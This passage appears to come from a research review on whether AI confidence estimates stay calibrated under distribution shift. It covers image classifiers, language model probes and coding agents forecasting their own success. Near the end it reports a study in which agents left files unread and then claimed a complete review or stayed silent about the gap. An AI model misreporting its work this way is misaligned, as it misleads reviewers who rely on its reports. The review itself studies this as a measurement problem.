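Temperature scaling changed these figures to 0.403 and 0.251. The classifiers were already close to calibrated on the clean images used to fit the temperature, so there was little to correct, and those images contained no information about clouds.

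Ensembles helped in only some conditions. For one geospatial model, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. These ensembles combined five linear classifiers that used the same fixed features, so their predictions probably differed less than those of the ten separately trained networks used by Ovadia and colleagues. The result does not show how an ensemble of complete geospatial models would perform.

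Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that averages over many possible functions from features to labels. This change roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. If this happens because the Gaussian process is less confident in general, an agent using it would make fewer confident mistakes in bad weather but ask more unnecessary questions in good weather.

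Deferral also failed under corruption. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased, and became slightly negative for a few networks. Excess error relative to a perfect confidence ranking, which would put every right answer above every wrong one, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud. Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot fix the ranking.

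Under corruption, the geospatial models' features and confidence both changed less than those of the general-purpose networks. On average, 14% of the geospatial models' test predictions were wrong with over 90% confidence even though the image's features had moved more than the median amount, compared with 6% for the general-purpose networks. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pretraining on satellite images encourages features that barely respond to disturbances, which leaves the classifier with no sign that the image has deteriorated. Their evidence is a correlation across 15 networks that also differ in architecture and training. One geospatial model, Panopticon, had stable features but made the fewest of these confident errors.

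The study also limits what one can infer from the ranking that Minderer and colleagues found. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again under cloud, then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The result was 0.07 at the middle level of cloud. This number is imprecise with only 16 networks, but the match also weakened under noise and blur. Knowing which network was best calibrated on clean images would have been little help in choosing one for cloudy weather.

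### When ensemble members agree on the wrong answer

Ensembles have the best record in these comparisons, but their benefit depends on how much their members differ. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles and Bayesian methods on six tasks with natural shifts. For convolutional networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single models by a wide margin. For transformers fine-tuned to detect toxic comments or predict the star ratings of reviews, ensembles brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members, which all start from the same pretrained weights, end up with nearly the same solution. They tested only one language model architecture, DistilBERT, which is small by current standards.

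They also found that ensembling mostly makes a model less confident, which improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. When single models were already fairly well calibrated, their ensembles tended to be underconfident.

In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, correcting each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while correcting the average gave better calibration on familiar data. Averaging calibrated members probably leaves the ensemble somewhat underconfident on familiar data, which may offset overconfidence under shift. Correcting the average removes this underconfidence.

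Bayesian methods that use a single network gave less consistent results. One of them, the Laplace approximation, estimates a distribution over weights around the trained values. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, it was the best calibrated of these methods on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but it tended to be overconfident on satellite images and microscope images of cells. *Laplace Redux* (2021) had reported better results on natural shifts, where the method's calibration was competitive with that of ensembles and temperature scaling.

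Some researchers have hoped to estimate a model's error rate without labels by measuring how often the members of an ensemble disagree. If the ensemble is calibrated in a suitable sense, the average rate at which two members disagree equals their average error rate, so 10% disagreement implies 10% errors. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that this reasoning is circular under shift, because checking that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data requires labels, which would reveal the error rate directly. Mistakes that all the members share also produce no disagreement.

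Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can help an agent decide which cases to hand over first. But the escalation threshold requires a probability of error, which disagreement alone does not give.

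### What synthetic corruptions can show

Much of this evidence comes from deliberately altered images. Altering images lets researchers change one thing at a time and measure how quickly calibration worsens, and it requires no new labels. Some findings also hold for natural shifts. Hekler and colleagues saw the newer models' advantage on both corrupted images and newly collected photographs, and ensembles of convolutional networks helped in both settings.

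A blurred copy of a test set contains the same classes in the same proportions as the original, so testing on it cannot reveal errors caused by label shift. In one task, Roschewitz and colleagues used chest X-rays from a different source, so the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together.

Energy-based calibration, which sets a separate temperature for each image, led earlier comparisons on synthetically corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its lead may have come from the small set of unrelated images that it, unlike its competitors, also used during calibration, rather than from the separate temperatures. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary temperature scaling the same kind of images, photographs of textures, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration on natural shifts. Density-aware calibration, another method designed for shift, helped substantially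 on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the opacity of their cloud corruption to each dataset, so the middle level does not correspond to any particular weather. The type of corruption affects which model looks best. Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose network, had the lowest ECE of all 16 models at the middle level of cloud, 0.09, but was only average under motion blur.

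Natural test sets can be misleading in other ways. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so comparisons between that network and newer ones, including the comparison by Hekler and colleagues, put it at a disadvantage. Seligmann and colleagues gave less weight to a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals because much of the performance loss came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from the data. A different layer might have avoided much of that loss.

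## Does a language model's confidence hold up in new domains?

Researchers who test an image classifier under shift usually know its training data and can pick images that differ from it. They can rarely do this with a large language model, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and seldom publish a full list of it. A question that looks new may have appeared in the training data many times.

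Operators know which questions they used to set up the confidence score, for example to fit a temperature, train a probe or choose an escalation threshold. For a language model, the most practical definition of shift is a difference between those questions and the ones the model receives in use. An operator who chooses a threshold using trivia questions and then uses the model to review contracts has created a shift, even if the training data included millions of contracts. Switching to another language can also create a shift. Events after the end of training are a clearer case of shift, because the training data cannot include them.

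Harder questions also lower accuracy, but a hard question need not be unfamiliar. Nobody can reliably predict, to within a year, how old a 30-year-old man will be when he dies, though the question is of a familiar kind. Who won a village election last week is an easy question for anyone who has read the result, but impossible for a model trained before the election. The difficulty of the first question is clear from its wording, while the second looks like thousands of others that the model can answer. Many studies of language models vary only the difficulty, so their good results do not show that confidence falls when knowledge is missing.

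### Five ways to get a confidence score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, one can rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters have 0.10 in total, the confidence in A is 75%. Free text is harder to score this way, because an answer may have a low probability only because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

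*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) describes another problem, which arises when models reason before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, C becomes a very likely next token whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A method called P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" or "Yes" as the confidence. Another method samples several answers and counts how often they agree, which takes more computation. Semantic entropy refines this count by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the samples spread over the groups.

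Drawing more samples from a model does not always improve its confidence estimates. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that going from 5 samples to 20 usually improved the Brier score, but gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, worsened from 0.127 to 0.141. When a model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often it gives that answer.

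Unlike verbalized confidence, which needs only a prompt, a probe needs access to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The usual linear probe calculates

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights fitted on examples with known right and wrong answers. Running a probe takes less computation than generating a single token.

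Yang and colleagues also distinguish between confidence that a particular answer is right and confidence that the model will answer the question correctly. These differ because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. To measure the second, they sampled 100 answers per question and compared the model's confidence with the share that were right. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence has zero error on this measure, but its ordinary Brier score would average 0.21. An agent needs the second kind of confidence when deciding whether to start a task, and the first when deciding whether to submit a finished result.

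### Stated confidence in 15 recent models

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions fell into four equal groups: physical puzzles, precise calculations, word-for-word recall from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know. For each question, the models gave an answer and the probability that it was right.

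The benchmark's reference point is a Brier score of 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse. But a Brier score also depends on accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than the reference point. A fairer comparison is with accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score each model would have got by always reporting its own overall accuracy. The last column of the table gives this figure for the two best models and the five that did worse than the reference point.

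| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Always reporting own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

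Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was very informative about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than they would have by stating the same confidence for every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Within each Claude family, newer models had better (lower) scores. Opus went from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models tested, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person's score is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

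The unknowable questions come closest to asking about events after training. One asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models tended to report 25% confidence on them, which was slightly too low because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. An agent that reported such low confidence would rightly ask for help. However, the kiosk question's wording makes it fairly obvious that a model could not know the answer.

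Flash-Lite's overconfidence came mainly from the physical puzzles and the recall questions, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The subject of a recall question is familiar, but the model may lack the specific fact. Image classifiers have a similar problem with new inputs that have familiar features, although the benchmark did not test whether this explains Flash-Lite's overconfidence.

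### When difficulty changes and nothing else does

Michael and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty with LifeEval, a test in their preregistered study of 11 models. The test gives each model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probabilities from US life tables.

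On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two versions while the chance of being right rose by 82, so the models adjusted for difficulty only a little more than half as much as they should have. Psychologists have long found the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people.

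Calibration varied widely between models. The five reasoning models were close to calibrated overall, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the six chat models were overconfident, with 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means roughly that it doesn't adjust at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 1.00, so it was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

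The study's other question sets show a similar pattern. Most models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%.

Correcting a model's confidence is therefore risky even on familiar material. An operator who tested a model only on LifeEval's 20-year questions would find it underconfident by 11.5 points and might adjust its confidence scores upwards. That adjustment would make the model more overconfident on the one-year questions, where it is already overconfident by almost 25 points.

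However, LifeEval provides little evidence about calibration in unfamiliar domains. Every question has the same form and includes the margin that makes it hard, and the life tables may have been in the training data. A model could do well on it and still be overconfident about subjects its training data barely covered.

### Is better information available inside the model?

A model's stated confidence might be wrong because the model has no good information about its own accuracy, or because that information has too little effect on the number it states. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

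They first had a model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then trained one probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and a second to predict the confidence the model stated when a separate prompt asked only for a rating. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

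If stated confidence drew directly on the accuracy signal, the two probes' weights should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the model computes the two quantities largely separately. They may still be related, because signals in perpendicular directions can rise and fall together, just as height and weight are correlated even though a chart plots them on perpendicular axes.

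Miao and Ungar's second comparison is more informative on that point. They took the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence and measured its similarity to the corresponding difference for accuracy. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the similarity reached +0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the activations that went with high confidence tended to go with low accuracy.

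They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model's effort on hard problems inflates its confidence. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to both rate its confidence and solve the problem may therefore be enough to cause the reversal. Either way, asking for confidence in a separate prompt looks safer.

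Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and altered the activations until the model's stated confidence matched it. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error of Mistral-7B from 0.351 to 0.033. The alteration that raises or lowers stated confidence also worked on three other datasets without refitting. But it only changes the number the model states, so the method can work in a new domain only if the accuracy probe still supplies the right targets there.

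### Probes trained on one task and used on another

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *The Confidence Manifold*. Using 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On new questions from the same set, the probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

The transfer tests covered eight of these models. On three other datasets, covering science questions, commonsense questions and claims to verify, the average AUROC of each model's probe was between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On HaluEval, which pairs questions with truthful and made-up answers, it was between 0.18 and 0.47. At 0.18, the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one 82% of the time. An agent that relied on that probe to decide when to ask for help would tend to act alone when it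 was wrong and ask when it was right.

The activations still contained the necessary information, since a probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. But the refitted probe's weights were almost perpendicular to those of the TruthfulQA probe. Someone with labelled examples could have refitted the failing probe or even reversed it, but without labels they could not have told from its scores that they were the wrong way round.

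Probes did better on an unfamiliar dataset when Cho and colleagues trained them on three others together. For Mistral-7B, average AUROC on the science, commonsense and claims sets rose from 0.39 to 0.81, and for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91. The three GPT-2 models, which are older and much smaller, stayed below 0.57. This average leaves out HaluEval, the worst case. The probes also scored answers that the researchers supplied, and may work differently on answers that a model generates itself.

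In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) did use the models' own answers, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Across seven datasets, probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or arithmetic. A probe trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained for it. A more complex system, which chose among 16 small networks for each input, did no better than a simple linear probe.

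The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Cho and colleagues compared joint training with single-dataset probes that performed close to chance, while Azizian and colleagues compared it with the best probe for each task. An AUROC of 0.81 is a large gain over near-chance probes but could fall well short of the best probe for a task. The test tasks also differed, since Cho and colleagues included no arithmetic. Azizian and colleagues also found that activations cluster mainly by task, and that the difference between right and wrong answers shows up only within each cluster. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a probe fitted in one cluster to work in another.

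Confidence estimates often transfer well enough within a domain to be useful. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on competition problems, which are harder but similar in subject and reasoning. Its Brier score was 0.050, compared with 0.037 for a probe trained on competition problems.

Calibration was very poor when both the subject and the difficulty changed. Yang and colleagues applied a GSM8K probe for gpt-oss-20b to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and got a Brier score of 0.863. The model answered 96% of the GSM8K problems correctly but only 4% of the SimpleQA questions. A constant confidence of just over 96% would produce almost the same score, so the probe seems to have carried over the success rate from its training questions. A probe trained on TriviaQA, which is also factual but much easier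 than SimpleQA, scored 0.089. Its typical error was about 30 percentage points, compared with 93 for the mathematics probe.

A probe's input also affects how well it transfers. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. Raw activations and attention patterns worked best on familiar data, but lost much of their advantage on new tasks. Compact summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their performance, probably because a probe trained on them is less likely to learn the subject of a question instead of the signs of an error. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

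Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven benchmarks and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes kept a modest ability to rank true claims above false ones, but they performed close to chance in several combinations of subject and probe. For two of the three models, simpler scores that needed no training were often as good or better.

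All of these probe experiments used English datasets, so they do not show whether a probe fitted in one language would work in another.

### Wrong numbers and wrong rankings

Recalibration on labelled cases from the new domain can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low, but it cannot fix a poor ranking. For example, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer SimpleQA questions correctly, and it got only 3% of them right. They then applied isotonic regression, which maps each stated confidence to the success rate found on labelled examples without reversing the order of the scores. Fitted on other SimpleQA questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.467 to 0.027. But the rank correlation between confidence and actual success was 0.02 before the correction and 0.04 after it, where 0 means no relationship. The corrected scores reflected the model's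 low accuracy but did not identify the few questions it would get right. An agent using these scores would ask for help every time, which is safe but means it would never answer a question itself.

For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation was 0.58. The model's stated confidence was already useful for deciding which questions to hand over, and recalibration improved the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.090.

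The main problem with stronger models' stated confidence, then, is that it is too high or too low. On LifeEval, the correlation between confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models, even though their confidence was still off on hard and easy questions. The correlation was 0.48 for the chat models, so their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were more likely to be right. The 0.94 comes from a test where the difficulty is explicit in the questions, and may not hold where it is hidden.

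P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy can fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones when a model has learned something false. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64 for these scores in four models. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about as good as a method based on the model's activations. A model that has learned a misconception gives it a high probability, repeats it across samples and rates it true when asked, so all three scores can fail at once.

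Probes can catch such errors when their training examples resemble the new task. When the examples don't, the probes' scores can stop matching how often answers are correct and stop ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Azizian and colleagues found that probes with an ordinary threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average on a task left out of training, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. Refitting a probe does not need much data. Srey and colleagues got most of a probe's performance from 128 to 256 labelled examples. But someone has to notice that the task has changed and supply the correct answers.

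## Do AI agents know when they are about to fail?

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. To decide whether to hand a task over, the agent needs to estimate the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, which is harder than judging whether a single answer is right. On difficult coding tasks, agents have greatly overestimated this probability, and their estimates have barely separated successes from failures. Predictors trained on records of past runs separate them better, but their probabilities often become inaccurate when the task or the agent changes.

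### Forecasts on 100 coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks to agents built on three different models. SWE-bench Pro is a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. When estimating before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. When estimating afterward, it also saw the proposed patch.

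| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made after the work had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

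Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of predictions on failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of predictions on successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. At that rate, an agent that asked for help whenever its estimate fell below 70% would have asked on only about 38% of the tasks it failed.

For all three models, AUROC was lower after the work than before it, even though the estimating agent had more information. With 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. The 95% intervals for Claude overlap, running from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. When the task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting in the browser's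 engine. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

A second opinion from another model would not have helped much. Before starting work, all three models gave forecasts on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct.

These tasks were hard for all three models, and language models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. The study therefore doesn't show how overconfident the same agents would be on work they usually do well.

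### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected confidence estimates when the agents were 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% and then to 47%. This growing doubt does not seem to have been a response to real trouble, which should have lowered the estimates further on attempts that later failed. Average confidence on successes stayed within 5 points of average confidence on failures throughout, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successes (by 46 points) than on failures (by 38).

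If Claude asked for help whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, it would typically carry on at the first checkpoint and ask for help by the halfway point, whether or not the attempt was going well. Its calibration seemed to improve between those points, as its average estimate went from 31 points too high to only 10, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 while its estimates remained much too high.

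*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

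Early doubt may be a poor predictor of failure because it can concern an approach that the agent later abandons. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-weight models answering difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change of direction and became more closely related afterwards.

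At the end of these runs, the agents' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score tested exceeded 0.60. The final figure is much better than the coding agents' 0.51 to 0.58, perhaps because a research question lists conditions that the agent can check its answer against. For this kind of task, an agent can use its confidence to decide whether to hand over a finished answer, but it has much less basis for deciding to stop halfway. In the study's tests, retrying after a low-confidence final answer worked better than intervening during the run.

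### Asking an agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing agent to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. One task in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, required searches to return an additional identifier. The proposed patch added a single line and failed, though the standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

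The new prompt reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failures that reviewers rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The average estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high, and each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). Its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, so the estimates got no better at ranking successes above failures. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw estimates to observed success rates, reduced the calibration error of the standard reviews to 0.01 without any search for bugs. Because the ranking was so weak, the rescaled estimates were probably close to 35% for nearly every task, which does not help an agent decide when to ask.

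*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that recalibration greatly reduced the Brier score on two code-generation benchmarks. But on one of them, BigCodeBench, the recalibrated predictions were still at most about 2% better than always predicting the average pass rate.

The results for Gemini and Claude were more encouraging. Their estimates fell by 18 and 16 points on failures, but by only 5 and 8 on successes. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. The search for bugs may therefore have produced new information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

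### Are newer models better?

Later results are mixed. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their predictions had little relation to how well they did on each task. In a second experiment, where agents made the prediction in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its scores. It predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs where it scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

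*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often newer models, acting as reviewers, accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result of the ten models, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. Claude Fable 5 accepted 93% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it rejected correct work (58%) almost as often as wrong work (60%).

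A yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between these two rejection rates. That gives about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra, the same range as the estimates coding agents made after finishing their work in the earlier study. The tasks differed, so the figures don't measure progress between the two generations, but they show that weak discrimination is still a problem in some reviews by newer models.

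Whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 underestimated its own ProgramBench scores but accepted 89% of the wrong work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

An agent's description of what it has done can be unreliable too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the unread files. A reviewer who sees only that report would overestimate the chance that the work is sound.

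### Can a learned predictor handle a new task?

A developer can train a predictor on past runs with known outcomes, rather than ask the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) fitted a simple linear model to 48 features of an agent's token probabilities, such as how the probabilities changed from step to step. The table compares predictors trained and tested on the same dataset with predictors trained on a different one.

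| Trained on | Used on | ECE, trained there | ECE, transferred | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Transfer worked well from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, which also tests factual knowledge, but poorly from SimpleQA to GPQA's difficult science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the transferred predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on those questions, but its probabilities were badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the change from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

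A change in the success rate probably contributed. The Brier score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.090) suggests that the agent solved only about 10% of the questions, so a calibration error of 0.504 would mean the predictor's average confidence was near 60%. The predictor may have carried over the higher success rate of its training dataset, as the mathematics probe in the previous section seems to have done. If so, its ranking of the questions would still be usable, but a confidence threshold calculated by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of asking for help would let far too many errors through.

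Training on more varied tasks improved calibration. A predictor trained on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks it had not seen, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. However, the seven-dataset predictor had a lower AUROC, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

Other work has reported better rankings on new tasks. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) built a predictor that learns how successful and failed runs differ. It worked on unseen tasks and models, often well before a run ended, but only after seeing a few examples from the new task. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) trained a small model to match a large coding agent and used it to score the risk of failure. Without further tuning, the score reached an AUROC of 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. The paper warns against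 reading this score as a probability.

### Can it handle a new agent?

A predictor's conditions also change when a company replaces the agent being monitored. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that saves computing costs by stopping benchmark runs once their outcome seems clear. It uses one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. On agents left out of training, the classifiers were 89% to 97% accurate.

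Such averages can hide large errors for particular agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this design on ten agents and 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, leaving each agent out of training in turn. The predictor stopped a run when either classifier was at least 95% confident. On average across the agents, its confidence in success was only 2 points too high. But for GPT-5 mini, only 78% of the predicted successes were real, so the predictor was 19 points overconfident. Its failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11 points overconfident.

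A 95% threshold makes sense when an error is 20 times as bad as asking a question. If an operator relied on these success predictions for GPT-5 mini, accepting its work would be, on average, more than four times as bad as asking.

The success predictions tended to be more overconfident for agents that succeeded less often. But adjusting for each agent's success rate, which requires labelled results from the new agent, did not remove the two large errors. They also persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the sample of tasks and the threshold. The differences were small for most pairs of agents, with a median of 2 points for success predictions and 4 for failure predictions.

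Cao could not reproduce the two errors on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor made no confident success predictions there for GPT-5 mini and only 45 failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6, too few to tell whether the gap was real. The main test was also easier than many real deployments, because the predictor had learned from other agents' attempts at the same set of tasks, whereas a company that changes its agent may also be giving it new tasks.

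### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to better estimate whether it would succeed. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each household task several times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step it stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed, and the main reward for that number was 1 minus its Brier score.

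Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that most attempts fail. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Confidence in the first three steps also became better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

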